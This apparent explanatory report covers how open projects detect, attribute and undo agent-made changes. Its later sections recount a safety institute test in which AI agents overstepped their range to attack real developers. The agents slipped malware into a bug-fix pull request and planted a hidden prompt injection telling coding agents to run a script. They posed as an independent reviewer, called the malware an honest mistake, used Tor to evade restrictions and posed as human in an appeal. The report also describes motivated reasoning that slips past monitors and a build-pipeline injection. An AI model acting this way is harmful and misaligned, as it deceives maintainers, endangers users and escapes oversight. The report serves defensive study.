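# Detecting, tracing and undoing harmful changes by AI agents in open-source code, package registries and wikis

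## How open projects accept and undo changes, and what AI agents alter

Anyone may read, copy and change the code of open-source software. Volunteers write and maintain much of this software, and most commercial programs contain some of it. Similarly, anyone may edit most Wikipedia articles. Because these projects accept work from strangers, they have always needed ways to find and remove bad work. Some of these strangers are now AI agents, which are programs built on language models that take many steps by themselves, such as writing code, opening accounts or sending messages. An agent's operator is whoever runs it and sets its task, and the developer is the company that trained the underlying model.

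Code repositories, package registries and wikis differ in who reviews a change before it reaches the public and in how much of it can be undone afterwards.

### From pull request to merged code

Most open-source projects keep their code in a repository on a hosting site, very often GitHub. The repository holds the current files and a history of changes, each recorded as a commit. An outsider who wants to fix a bug cannot change the repository directly, so they make their own copy, called a fork, commit the fix there, and open a pull request, which is a proposal to bring the change into the original. According to GitHub's *About pull requests*, automated tests usually then run on the proposed code, collaborators comment on it line by line, and the contributor revises it. A maintainer, who has authority to accept changes, then merges the pull request or closes it.

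By default, anyone with an account can open a pull request on a public project, but maintainers have recently gained ways to restrict this. GitHub's *New repository settings for configuring pull request access* (2026) announces two settings, one that turns pull requests off and one that accepts them only from people with write access. A later option, explained in GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise*, caps how many pull requests an outsider can have open at once. Pull requests that an AI agent opens for a user count towards that user's cap.

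The main strength of this system is that maintainers review changes before users are exposed to them. Until a maintainer merges it, the proposed code is publicly visible but not part of the software. Automated tests are a partial exception. They often run the submitted code on machines the project uses before anyone has read it, so a pull request can do damage without being accepted. GitHub (2021) began requiring a collaborator's approval before these tests run for a first-time contributor.

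Undoing a merged change means adding a new change that reverses it. GitHub's *Reverting a pull request* explains that the revert is a new pull request, which someone with write access has to merge. If later commits changed the same lines, the revert may conflict with them, and a person has to resolve the conflict by hand. The revert restores the files to their earlier state, but the bad commit stays visible in the history, and copies that other people made in the meantime do not change.

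### From package upload to automatic install

Most users never visit the repository. They install a package, which is a bundled release of the software, from a registry such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. Packages depend on other packages, so one install may fetch dozens of them, most of which the user did not choose.

Anyone with a PyPI account can publish a package, and nobody reviews it before it goes live. Reviewing every package first would be hard with the staff available. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) reports 700 to 800 new projects a day, and its *Project Quarantine*, an account of the registry's tools in 2024, counted one full-time security employee. Instead, outside researchers scan new uploads after they are published, and users can flag packages with a report button.

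Users are exposed to a malicious release as soon as it is uploaded. In March 2026 attackers obtained a publishing token for LiteLLM, a popular package that passes requests to language models from different companies. They uploaded versions containing malware that ran on installation, collected credentials and files, and sent them to a remote server. The first report reached PyPI an hour and 19 minutes after the upload, and administrators had blocked the package within two hours and 32 minutes of the upload. By then the malicious versions had more than 119,000 downloads, or roughly 780 a minute, while the package normally gets around 1,700 installs a minute. From this ratio PyPI calculated that 40 to 50% of all installs were fetching the newest version. The rest had "pinned" an older version, meaning they told the installer exactly which one to use. The number of affected machines may be lower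 than the number of downloads, since one machine can download a package many times.

Much of this spread happens through other software that depends on the compromised package. Willison (2026), in *LiteLLM Hack*, relays Daniel Hnyk's count of 2,337 packages that depended on LiteLLM. Of these, 88% had version requirements that allowed the bad release.

Registries can withdraw packages to different degrees. An owner can "yank" a release, which marks it as withdrawn, though installers can still fetch it. An administrator can quarantine a whole project, which hides it from installers and stops its owner from changing it, and can restore it if the alarm was false. Outright removal is almost irreversible. PyPI built quarantine because removal had been its main tool, which made acting quickly on a mistaken report a serious error.

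None of these affects a computer that has already run the package. Datadog Security Labs advised assuming that all credentials on any machine that had installed the bad LiteLLM versions were exposed, and looking for anything the malware had left behind. Trent (2026) writes in *From Compromised Package to Cloud Breach* that "package removal is not containment". A stolen key works from anywhere until its owner replaces it. Trent also describes a campaign in which the malware took credentials even when the user cancelled the install partway through. If the stolen credentials include publishing tokens, the thieves can use them to poison more packages, so one late discovery may lead to several new incidents.

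Registries and toolmakers have begun to put limits on automatic installation. GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) announced that npm, which GitHub owns, would stop running the install scripts of dependencies unless a project explicitly allowed them. Robert's *For sixteen years, npm install executed arbitrary code* reports that version 12 came out on 8 July 2026, and that since April pnpm, a rival installer, has by default waited 24 hours before accepting a new version. A one-day wait would have kept out the LiteLLM malware, but it also delays urgent security fixes.

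Blocking install scripts stops fewer attacks than it seems to. Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked* that attackers took over the official Python package for Microsoft's Agent Framework in November 2026 and released two malicious versions in about half an hour. *Two malicious agent-framework releases hit PyPI in 33 minutes*, an analysis by the security company Aikido, found that the credential stealer ran every time Python started, so it did not need an install script.

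### From wiki edit to published page

When an editor saves a change to a wiki page, the next reader normally sees the new version. Automatic filters stop certain edits before publication, administrators protect certain pages, and some language editions of Wikipedia hold back newcomers' edits until an experienced editor has approved them. For most edits to the English edition, though, review happens after publication, when volunteers look through lists of recent changes.

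This works because the wiki keeps every past revision of a page, and an editor can restore one in moments. O'Reilly's *Reverting Edits* advises reverting vandalism rather than deleting it by hand, because the vandal may have overwritten good text that deletion would not bring back. Reverting gets harder with delay. GCcollab's *How do I revert changes to a page*, a help page for a Canadian government wiki, gives the example of an edit that adds a paragraph and a later one that rewrites it. The software can no longer remove the first edit automatically, so a person has to decide what to keep.

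Reverting a wiki edit fully restores the article, and nobody has to change their passwords. A false sentence can still mislead people who read it before the revert, and other sites may have copied it. Package registries also publish first and check later, but they can't undo a harmful change as completely.

### Agents, scripted bots and people who use AI

Automated editing is much older than language models. Bots have worked on Wikipedia since 2002, and one of them, Lsjbot, had produced 2.7 million short articles by 2014. A conventional bot follows a script, so it makes the same change whenever it is given the same page. Wikipedia's bot policy, as worded in 2024, relies on this predictability. An operator applies for permission, states precisely what the bot will do, and usually runs a short supervised trial. The bot edits from its own account, which has a name that identifies it as a bot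 and must make the operator's account easy to find. If the bot breaks something, the operator repairs the damage. Administrators may block an unapproved bot on sight.

An AI agent receives a goal and chooses its own steps, so its operator often cannot say in advance what it will do. TomWikiAssist, an agent that edited Wikipedia in early 2026, was instructed to edit but chose the articles itself, according to its blog as quoted in Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the 'I'm Being Censored' Playbook*. Good behaviour on fifty trial pages is also weaker evidence about the fifty-first for an agent than for a script. Wikipedia's bot policy already bars unsupervised bots from making changes that depend on context, including spelling corrections, and most of the changes people would want a language model to make are of this kind.

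People who use AI but decide for themselves what to submit are doing what the bot policy calls "assisted editing". The policy separates this from bot editing, which can run without human decisions after launch. Wikipedia's editors kept a similar distinction when they tightened their rules in March 2026. *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026) reports that editors may not put text from a language model into articles, but may ask a model to suggest refinements to their own writing and adopt some after reviewing them.

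The boundary is clear in principle but much less so in practice. A person who approves two hundred suggestions without reading them has decided very little, and under the bot policy such high-speed editing may count as bot editing even with a human at the keyboard. Code has the same problem, because one GitHub account can contain both its owner's commits and an agent's. An agent signature, a visible mark such as a "Co-authored-by" line, distinguishes the two, but only if nobody has removed it or switched it off.

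### What goes wrong, and who causes it

Malicious changes contain something meant to do harm, like the code that an agent submitted to a real software project during a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute. An agent running on Anthropic's model Claude has also uploaded a package to the PyPI registry. Reading the code carefully or running it in isolation can in principle expose a malicious change.

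Large numbers of poor or unwanted changes are a separate problem. Even if none is dangerous, they do harm by taking up volunteers' time. Better inspection does not help much, because volunteers already have too little time to inspect changes.

Another category is changes that look acceptable, and may even be good, but that an agent made without the disclosure or permission a project requires. Project members can object because they are entitled to set the terms on which they work. Undisclosed agents also mislead reviewers, who decide how closely to check a change partly by assuming that its contributor understood it and will be around to answer for it. Reading the code more closely cannot reveal the breach, because the fault is not in the code. These categories overlap, since a harmful change can be hidden in a flood of harmless ones.

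The same change can have different causes. An operator may intend harm and use the agent as a tool. Blocking that person's account achieves little if they can open another. But the operator is probably careless far more often. GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source*, a February 2026 post on the rising volume of contributions, maintains that most contributors act in good faith. But Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation said in Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* that many people who now submit security reports cannot answer a maintainer's follow-up questions about them. A message to a careless operator may stop the problem, provided that someone can find the operator.

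An agent may also exceed its task. Its operator asked for something legitimate, perhaps with limits, and the agent did something else. The operator may be as surprised as the maintainer, and the model's developer needs to know, because other agents on the same model may do the same. Telling this apart from carelessness requires a record of what the operator asked for, which outsiders seldom have. For TomWikiAssist, the public account of its instructions came from the agent's own blog, which is weak evidence. If an instruction is as loose as "edit Wikipedia", it is unclear whether the agent had any limit to exceed.

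### Four jobs, and who pays for them

The people who maintain an open project therefore have to detect a harmful change, attribute it to an account and then to whoever is behind the account, contain it so that it reaches nobody else, and repair what it has already affected. The LiteLLM case involved all four tasks, although the attackers were human. Thirteen users reported the package, and PyPI quarantined it. PyPI traced the stolen token to a compromised release of Trivy, a security scanner that the project used. Repair meant replacing tokens, deleting the bad releases and moving the project to a safer way of publishing. A harmful change can be contained before it is attributed, and on a registry it should be. Attribution takes more steps when an agent made the change, because the change has to be traced from the account to the agent, then to the operator, and sometimes to the developer.

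All four jobs take human time, and agents have made changes much easier to submit. When projects took changes by mailing list, a contributor had to learn the project's customs and format a patch correctly before anyone would look at it. GitHub calls this friction an imperfect filter. It kept out some people who would have been useful, but most submissions came from people who had engaged with the project. Pull requests reduced the friction, and language models have nearly removed it. A program can now produce a pull request in seconds, but someone still has to work out whether the change is correct, safe and wanted by the project.

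Robinson's figures give an idea of the scale, though they are for security reports rather than code. He told Axios that a popular project used to receive two or three reports a week, and that some now receive hundreds at once. Each report can take a maintainer two to eight hours. At the old rate, they could take four to 24 hours a week, which is already a lot for a volunteer. A batch of 200 would take at least 400 hours, or ten full working weeks. Maintainers cannot discard the reports unread, because some agents find real flaws. The security company Aisle used an agent to find three flaws in OpenSSL, a cryptographic library that much of the internet relies on.

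Models can read code as well as write it, which has made reviewing easier to some extent, and GitHub was exploring automated sorting of incoming work. But a sender loses almost nothing when a submission is rejected, while a wrongly accepted one may put every user of the project at risk. Maintainers also have to look after the good contributions they accept, often for years. *AI-assisted programming may decrease the productivity of experienced developers*, a peer-reviewed conference paper, examined open-source projects after the arrival of GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot. It found that productivity rose, but its title refers to a possible decline among the experienced programmers who have to review and rework what others produce.

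The backlog is itself a security problem. In *The Maintainer's Dilemma*, spf13 describes pull requests that have waited for years, across more projects than one person can keep up with. A vulnerability report for one of those projects, Afero, had been open since June 2025, and spf13 found it only while writing the post.

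## Telling agent-written code from human-written code

A project may ban AI agents, cap their pull requests or require them to disclose themselves. To enforce these rules, maintainers need to know which changes an agent made. Many agents sign their work, so the simplest check is to look for a signature. These signatures are mostly accurate. If a change has no signature, a statistical classifier can use the change itself to estimate the probability that an agent wrote it. Classifiers find some unsigned agent work, but most of their alarms are false because agents still write a small minority of commits.

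### Where agents leave their names

Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, searched more than 180 million repositories for four kinds of trace. Some agents, such as Devin and GitHub's Copilot agent, commit from their own accounts. Others use the programmer's account and add a line to the commit message. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, adds a "Co-authored-by" line, which now names the model, according to the programming blog VelvetShark. Aider, an open-source tool, adds its name to the programmer's in the author field. The fourth kind of trace is a configuration or instruction file kept in the repository for an agent to read, such as CLAUDE.md. These files suggest that somebody on the project has set up an agent, but they don't show which commits it wrote.

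In *Agentic Much?*, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) also checked the labels and branch names of pull requests, since some agents start every branch name with the same prefix. In February 2026, they searched 128,018 active GitHub projects for 196 patterns covering 63 agents, and estimated that 22 to 29% of the projects had adopted a coding agent.

These patterns are fairly accurate. Robbes and colleagues checked about 400 flagged commits by hand and found that 2% were clear mistakes and another 5% were borderline. Khosravani and Mockus labelled 495 detections. Every match on an agent's own account was correct, as were about 90% of the message signatures and 87% of the author-name matches in their latest data; some of the incorrect name matches were people called Claude.

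File names need more care as evidence that a project uses an agent. Aider's website recommends putting instructions for the agent in CONVENTIONS.md, but many projects already use that name for ordinary style rules, so Robbes and colleagues dropped it from their list. AGENTS.md began with OpenAI's agent Codex, but dozens of agents now use it, so it no longer identifies any one of them.

A signature also doesn't show how much of the work the agent did. Khosravani and Mockus confirmed 146 message signatures, seven of which were on commits that a person had written with the agent's help. They suggest reading such a signature as "agent-touched".

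### How signatures get lost

Anyone who checks only one kind of signature will miss most agent commits. In their October 2025 data, Khosravani and Mockus found 850,157 commits by Claude Code. A search for the agent's own account found only 28,154 of them, or 3.3%. The total of 850,157 is itself a minimum, because it includes only commits that kept some trace of the agent.

The easiest way to remove an agent's signature is to turn it off. Claude Code has a setting for this, and Cursor, another coding agent, lets both users and administrators disable its signature. Git, the program that records commits, doesn't check the author's name either, because the name and email address are ordinary settings. *Be Honest When Claude Code Writes Your Software* (Tietze, 2025) recommends using them to name Claude Code as the author of what it writes, but they accept any other name.

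Signatures also disappear by accident. Many projects "squash" a pull request when they merge it, which combines its commits into one and can drop the agent's name. This probably explains why Khosravani and Mockus found only 843 signed Codex commits, even though AIDev, a public dataset of pull requests by coding agents, contains 814,522 pull requests from Codex. Claude Code, by contrast, usually commits directly, so a census of pull requests misses 79% of the repositories in which its commits appear. Which agent seems most active therefore depends largely on whether one counts pull requests or signed commits.

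Some uses of AI tools leave no signature. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives as examples inline edits and code that a programmer commits after an AI tool writes it on their machine. In December 2024, 92,276 projects contained Copilot's configuration file, but fewer than 0.5% of commits carried a trace of Copilot.

Signatures can be false as well. After a change in March 2026, Microsoft's editor VS Code reportedly credited Copilot as co-author whether or not the programmer had used it. TechRadar reports that Microsoft reversed this in version 1.119, which adds the credit only if the user chooses it. By then the false credits were in permanent code histories. *Revert commit message due to a bug in VS code* is a request filed with 3GPP, the body that sets mobile-phone standards, to remove one such line.

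### A test on 7.8 million commits

To measure how well a classifier does without signatures, researchers need commits whose authors they already know. In *Agent or Human?*, Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026) removed the signatures from signed commits and tested whether classifiers could still pick them out.

The study collected 7,837,946 commits from 1,226 established GitHub repositories, covering three 15-month periods. The first period predates AI coding assistants, the second predates coding agents, and the third runs from June 2025 to August 2026. The study used signatures to label commits from five agents: Claude Code, Copilot, Cursor, Devin and Google's Jules. Claude Code made 83% of these commits. Codex was left out because the study's rules could not identify its commits. After removing known bots, the study classed commits with no recognised AI signature as "human".

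They then deleted lines that credited an agent, linked to its website or came from its standard template, and replaced any remaining tool names with a placeholder. They trained the classifiers on some repositories and tested them on others, so that a classifier could not succeed by memorising the habits of one project.

A classifier gives each commit a score, and researchers judge the scores in several ways:

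- **AUC** is the probability that a randomly chosen agent commit scores higher than a randomly chosen human one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.
- **Recall** is the share of agent commits that the classifier flags, once somebody has set a score above which it raises an alarm.
- **Precision** is the share of flagged commits that really are an agent's.

Agents made 5.9% of the commits in the full test set. The best classifier on that set used the frequencies of particular words and symbols in the commit message and the changed code. It ranked commits well, with an AUC of 0.859, but flagged only 49.7% of the agent commits. Its precision was 0.332, so about two of every three commits it flagged were labelled human. A second classifier used 32 measurements, such as message length and the types of file changed, and reached an AUC of 0.792 and a precision of 0.184.

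Horikawa and colleagues gave a large language model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, 16 labelled examples and asked it to score a sample of 4,000 commits. Its AUC was 0.802, compared with 0.783 for the 32-measurement classifier on the same sample, a difference that could be due to chance.

Some of the false alarms may be correct, since the dataset counts an agent's commit as human if the signature was switched off. Nobody knows how many such commits it contains. The detector may also miss more agent commits in practice than it did in the test, because the test's agent commits came from people who had left the signature on, and people who hide their use of an agent may also edit its messages.

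The classifiers rely mostly on length. In a typical repository, the median Claude Code message has 73 words and the median human message has 10. The word-based classifier did just as well on the message alone, with an AUC of 0.859, but its AUC fell to 0.716 on the code alone. A classifier that used only three numbers (words in the message, lines changed and files changed) reached 0.789, almost the same as the one with 32 measurements.

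Horikawa and colleagues then compared agent commits with human commits of similar size from the same repository, programming language and month. For Claude Code, the AUC of the 32-measurement classifier fell from 0.786 to 0.543, barely better than guessing, and that of the word-based classifier fell from 0.860 to 0.600. Copilot's commits remained somewhat easier to recognise, with AUCs of 0.692 and 0.737 respectively.

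Classifiers will tend to mistake a person who makes large, carefully documented changes for an agent, and may miss an agent whose operator asks for short messages. The differences between people and agents may also be shrinking on their own. Human messages grew longer between the earliest and latest periods, and the classifiers were worse at separating agents from today's programmers than from those of 2023 and 2024.

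### What the base rate does to an alarm

An AUC of 0.859 and a precision of 0.332 may look contradictory. The explanation is the base rate, which is the share of all commits that an agent wrote. If π is this share, r is the recall and f is the false-positive rate (the share of human commits that the classifier wrongly flags), then

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

The numerator is the number of correct alarms, and the denominator is the number of all alarms. For the best classifier, π is 0.059, r is 0.497 and the precision is 0.332, which implies that f is about 0.063. The classifier flags roughly half of the agent commits and only 6% of the human ones, but there are 16 times as many human commits. Out of 1,000 commits, 59 are by agents and 941 are by humans. The classifier flags 29 of the agent commits and 59 of the human ones.

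The table keeps r and f fixed and changes only the share of agent commits.

| Share of commits sought | Number per 100,000 | Correct alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 50,000 | 24,850 | 3,140 | 89% |
| 5.9% | 5,900 | 2,930 | 5,900 | 33% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 5 | 6,270 | 0.08% |

The last row describes a maintainer looking for commits that are much rarer than agent commits in general, such as those from one unauthorised agent. Its figures are optimistic because they rely on the classifier working as well on these commits as on those in the test. If each alarm takes five minutes to check, the maintainer spends more than 500 hours to find five commits. For even half the alarms to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 6% to about 0.005%.

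The base rate also changes over time. Khosravani and Mockus found that in projects with at least one signed AI commit, the AI share of commits, excluding bots, rose from 1.6% in December 2025 to 6.7% in March 2026. Horikawa and colleagues trained a classifier on commits from June 2025 and tested it unchanged over the next 14 months. Its precision for Claude Code rose from 0.028 to 0.320, while that agent's share of the test commits grew from 0.3% to 10.8%. The classifier had not become better at ranking commits; its precision rose because a larger share of them came from Claude Code.

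Horikawa and colleagues found that agents made 31.6% of the commits with the top 1% of scores from the 32-measurement classifier, more than five times their share in the whole test set. But this group contained only 5.3% of all the agent commits. A maintainer with time to read a few commits closely could reasonably use the scores to choose them. The scores are not a good enough reason to reject a change or to accuse its contributor of hiding an agent.

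### Why other studies report better figures

*Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (Ghaleb, 2026) describes a classifier that identifies which of five agents wrote a pull request. It reports an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 97.2% on 33,580 pull requests. Agents wrote all of them, so the test could not show how often the classifier would mistake a person for an agent. Codex, which wrote 65% of the pull requests and was easy to recognise, also raised the average. For Claude Code, which wrote 458, recall was only 57%.

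A follow-up, *AgenTag* (Ghaleb, 2026), added 6,618 pull requests from human accounts and removed the agents' signatures, links and names before training the classifier. With equal numbers of agent and human pull requests, the F1 score was 0.89. It was 0.85 when the classifier used only the title and description, and 0.81 in a stricter test on repositories that were not in the training data.

The equal numbers make this result look better than it would in use. If AgenTag's errors fall equally on both groups, it catches 89% of agent pull requests and wrongly flags 11% of human ones. If agents wrote 5.9% of the pull requests, its precision would then be about 34%, almost the same as that of the best classifier in Horikawa and colleagues' test, though AgenTag would catch more of the agents' work. Its task is easier in one respect, since a pull request usually contains more text than a single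 commit.

AgenTag also shows that removing signatures hurts the detection of some agents much more than others. Without them, the classifier's F1 score fell from 0.992 to 0.983 for Codex and from 0.717 to 0.446 for Claude Code. Even after Copilot's name is removed, a clue remains, because 97% of its pull requests begin with a commit called "Initial plan". A maintainer can spot this without any software, at least until the pattern changes.

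Lists of such habits can be wrong. Ghaleb's earlier study gave long, multi-line commit messages as the mark of Codex, but AgenTag found that Codex writes unusually short ones. The earlier study had measured how useful message format was for recognising Codex, but not in which direction Codex differed from other agents. Signatures can cause a similar error, because a "Co-authored-by" line adds a line and makes a one-line message look longer.

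### New agents and later months

A classifier in real use will have to detect agents that did not exist when it was trained. Horikawa and colleagues simulated this by leaving out one agent at a time, along with every repository in which it appeared. When they left out Claude Code, the word-based classifier's AUC fell to 0.524, so the vocabulary it had learned from the other agents was almost useless. The 32-measurement classifier did better, at 0.702, presumably because length is a more general clue than wording. But at an alarm threshold set on the other agents, it caught only one in 200 of Claude Code's commits. With Copilot left out, the AUCs were 0.630 for the word-based classifier and 0.706 for the 32-measurement one.

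The 32-measurement classifier scored much higher on Cursor, Devin and Jules, with AUCs of 0.893 or more, but there are reasons not to rely on these scores. Devin had only 75 commits in the test, and all three scores may be higher because of the many wordy Claude Code commits in the training data. For Jules, 98% of the alarms were false despite an AUC of 0.921, because Jules had made only 0.2% of the commits.

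AgenTag's AUC of 0.84 for new agents measures how well it separates an unfamiliar agent from four familiar ones. The comparison included no people, so the figure doesn't measure how well AgenTag tells new agents from humans. AgenTag can also learn to recognise a new agent from ten labelled pull requests without retraining. This is useful once the agent has a name and a few known examples, but an agent whose operator is hiding it may have neither.

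Classifiers also become less reliable as agents and projects change how they work, though the decline isn't steady. Horikawa and colleagues trained a classifier on data from June 2025. Its AUC for Copilot fell from 0.83 in July 2025 to 0.61 in May 2026, then rose to 0.78 by August. The most likely explanation is that Copilot's templates changed, since the share of its messages containing an "Initial plan" line dropped from 26.3% in February 2026 to 8.8% in April and later recovered. If so, the classifier had partly been recognising a template that the masking had missed.

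For Claude Code, the word-based classifier's AUC fell from 0.733 to 0.631 over the same 14 test months. Retraining on all the data up to July 2026 raised it to 0.801, but more training data brought no clear improvement for Copilot. Keeping a classifier useful would therefore mean regularly collecting newly signed commits, which depends on enough people leaving the signatures on.

### Authorship and harm

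Even a classifier that identified every agent commit would not show a maintainer which ones were harmful. Khosravani and Mockus found that projects reverted 1.1% of Claude Code's commits, against 1.6% of commits by people in the same projects. For OpenHands, an open-source agent, the rate was 1.38%, against 1.03% for people. Revert rates are a crude measure of quality and a very poor measure of deliberate attacks, which are rare and may go unnoticed. Still, these figures give no reason to presume that a commit is bad because an agent wrote it.

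A missing signature is also weak evidence that a person wrote the code. Ghaleb searched the 6,618 pull requests labeled as human in AIDev and found that 334, or 5%, disclosed the use of an AI tool. This count excludes any that used one without disclosing it.

Horikawa and colleagues describe a dispute of this kind at an open-source media player. A contributor's pull request changed 95 files and added 8,770 lines. The commits had no agent signature, and the contributor said that AI tools had only provided autocompletion. The maintainer closed the pull request as probably AI-generated, and more than 240 users endorsed the maintainer's comment. The public evidence does not settle who was right, nor would a classifier's score. A project that needs to know has to require contributors to record AI use when they make the commit, which still depends on their honesty. A project can also decline such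 a large change from an outsider without deciding whether an agent wrote it.

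## Catching malicious pull requests and false reviewers

A maintainer who cannot tell whether an agent wrote a pull request must still decide whether it is safe to merge. Two campaigns in 2026 tested how well open-source projects do this. In July, an agent hid malware behind a bug fix and used a false account to vouch for the change. In February, another agent attacked the automated checks that run before a maintainer has read anything.

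### A cyber test that reached real people

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests advanced AI models, including their ability to carry out cyberattacks. For the cyberattack tests, it uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an agent might be asked to retrieve protected data. According to its August 2026 incident report, AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times on two versions of a range between 25 and 28 July 2026. In 10 of these runs, agents took 19 actions outside the test, against real people and organisations. Agents running on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and one run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced the other two. Most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, so they were not 19 separate incidents.

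Gooding's *UK Cyber Test* retells that agent's 34.5-hour run from the institute's technical report. The agent searched the public internet for terms related to the fictional network and, by coincidence, found two real developers who had nothing to do with the test. According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*, one clue that misled it was the domain in a developer's email address, which also appeared in the range's network records. The agent wrongly concluded that a machine inside the range would automatically install the next release of myNetwork, a program this developer maintained, and that malicious code in that release would let it into the range.

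The agent looked up the developers' email addresses and GitHub activity, and created several accounts under invented names. It used one of them to open a pull request that looked like an ordinary bug fix but also contained malware. The institute found three successive versions of the malicious code. Some of the code stayed inactive during automated tests, and some made an installation appear successful while downloading another script.

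The agent also tried to bypass the review. On myPhotos, another project by the same developer, it opened an issue, a public thread for reporting bugs or asking questions. In a hidden comment in the issue, it planted a prompt injection, which is text intended to make an AI system that reads it treat it as an instruction. GitHub does not display such comments, but a coding agent that fetches the issue receives them. The agent addressed the injection to Claude Code, Codex and Cursor by name, with instructions to download and run a script. It also sent five file transfers under false names. Two carried malware, and in the other three the agent urged the maintainer to merge and release the change. The institute could not determine whether anyone opened them.

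### How a student and a maintainer stopped it

Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old student at the University of Texas at Dallas who was not part of the project, recognized that the pull request was malicious. He tested the code in a Docker container, which isolates a program from the rest of the computer, and warned the maintainer. The test briefly let the agent run commands inside the container, but it found no credentials there and did not get out.

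After the warning, the agent edited its earlier posts, rewrote its commit history and claimed that the malicious code was left over from private testing. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the agent called it an "honest mistake", appeared to correct it, and then tried to add the malicious code again. The agent also used a second account in the thread to pose as a myNetwork user who had independently reviewed the change and found it safe, and it timed the two accounts' comments so that they would seem unrelated.

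Demir, the one person who had found the malware, did not know that he was arguing with an AI agent. He told Reuters that the replies from both accounts made him doubt his conclusion. SC Media reports that he confirmed the code was malicious by running it in isolation and using Claude to help evaluate it. The maintainer then closed the pull request, having concluded that it contained malware.

The institute discovered the attack separately through its own security monitoring, which on the morning of 28 July flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The agent had been using Tor to get past restrictions on GitHub. Staff began reviewing its activity within minutes and soon found the pull request. Within an hour of the alert, they had ended every run and isolated the machines. They later reviewed all 122 runs, which contained 212,840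 messages. The institute also worked with GitHub to remove what the agent had left on the site and notify the users it had dealt with. It found no evidence of real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on people being vigilant.

The review also found unplanned cooperation between agents. One Mythos 5 agent had left a GitHub access token in a public file as part of its attack. Agents in other runs found the token, took over the account and used a shared repository to leave one another instructions. When GitHub suspended the account, an agent posed as a human to appeal. Because several agents can share an account this way, a maintainer who sees the same account twice may be dealing with two different agents.

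### The test conditions, and what later studies add

The institute's test setup made this behaviour more likely. It deliberately gave the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which are filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests. It did not tell the agents to avoid deceiving people or specify which uses of the internet were off limits. Willison was most surprised by the lack of any network sandboxing.

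In the two most serious Mythos 5 runs, the agents had also mistakenly received the instructions for the easier range while working on the harder one. These instructions prohibited the intended way in. XenoSpectrum reports that in seven of ten Mythos 5 runs with flawed instructions, the agent tried to attack the prohibited route anyway. The error only partly explains the agents' behavior, because some also went out of bounds when they had the instructions they needed.

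The incident therefore shows what a maintainer may face, but not how often. The institute knew of no clear sign of similar activity outside testing.

On 23 October 2026, the institute and Anthropic each published a further analysis. The institute's *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) replayed the attack in a simulation with no internet access. The researchers edited the agent's summary of its progress to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the test, then resumed the run just before the agent submitted its malicious change. With about four such edits, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Yet even with 16 edits, it continued the attack in every sample. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3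 of 25 samples.

Mythos 5 often justified its actions with poor reasoning. For example, it inferred from a CLAUDE.md file in the repository that the maintainer was an AI agent, although a human programmer who uses Claude Code would have the same file. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" because every clearly invalid argument they found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Operators who monitor an agent's reasoning will find it harder to catch an attack when that reasoning includes an excuse. Anthropic concluded that its after-the-fact monitor would probably have missed a separate Mythos 5 incident for this reason.

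The institute also tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios, each with a cybersecurity challenge and an outside target that the agent was not supposed to touch. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to that target.

| Developer | Model | Share of samples with an attempted delivery |
|---|---|---:|
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1% |
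| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |

These rates are hard to apply to real projects. In 89% of its samples, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning stated that the results it was getting were fabricated, so it might behave differently on the real internet. The newer Anthropic models often suspected that they were being tested for alignment, meaning whether they behave as intended. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic thinks better training may have contributed to these models' lower rates, while the institute cannot rule out that they behaved well because they recognised the test.

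When Mythos 5 did not complete an attack, it mainly cited a practical obstacle in its reasoning. In one sample, it could not create a GitHub account because it could not get past the CAPTCHA, a test meant to block automated sign-ups. Such checks evidently stop some attacks, though the agent got around GitHub's in July.

### An attack on the build pipeline

Unlike the July agent, an account called hackerbot-claw tried to do damage without needing a maintainer to accept its code. Between 27 February and 2 March 2026, it opened 16 pull requests and two issues and posted eight comments across nine repositories belonging to six organisations. Its profile described it as an AI agent running on Claude Opus 4.5, but that is only the account's own claim. It targeted build pipelines, which automatically test and package code, often before anyone reviews it. Trivy, the security scanner later involved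 in the LiteLLM theft, had to recover from the campaign.

*When an AI agent came knocking*, by Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper, describes the attempts against Datadog, a company that makes monitoring software. Datadog receives nearly 10,000 internal and external pull requests a week and checks them with BewAIre, a system it built on language models. BewAIre extracts the changes, adds context and classifies them as benign or malicious, with reasons. If it classifies them as malicious, the security team receives an alert.

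The first pull request arrived at 05:26:25 UTC. It contained a file with a command hidden in its name. One of the repository's jobs copied the names of changed files into a script without treating them as untrusted, so the machine tried to run the command 17 seconds after the pull request opened. This first attempt failed, and BewAIre raised an alert 16 seconds after it.

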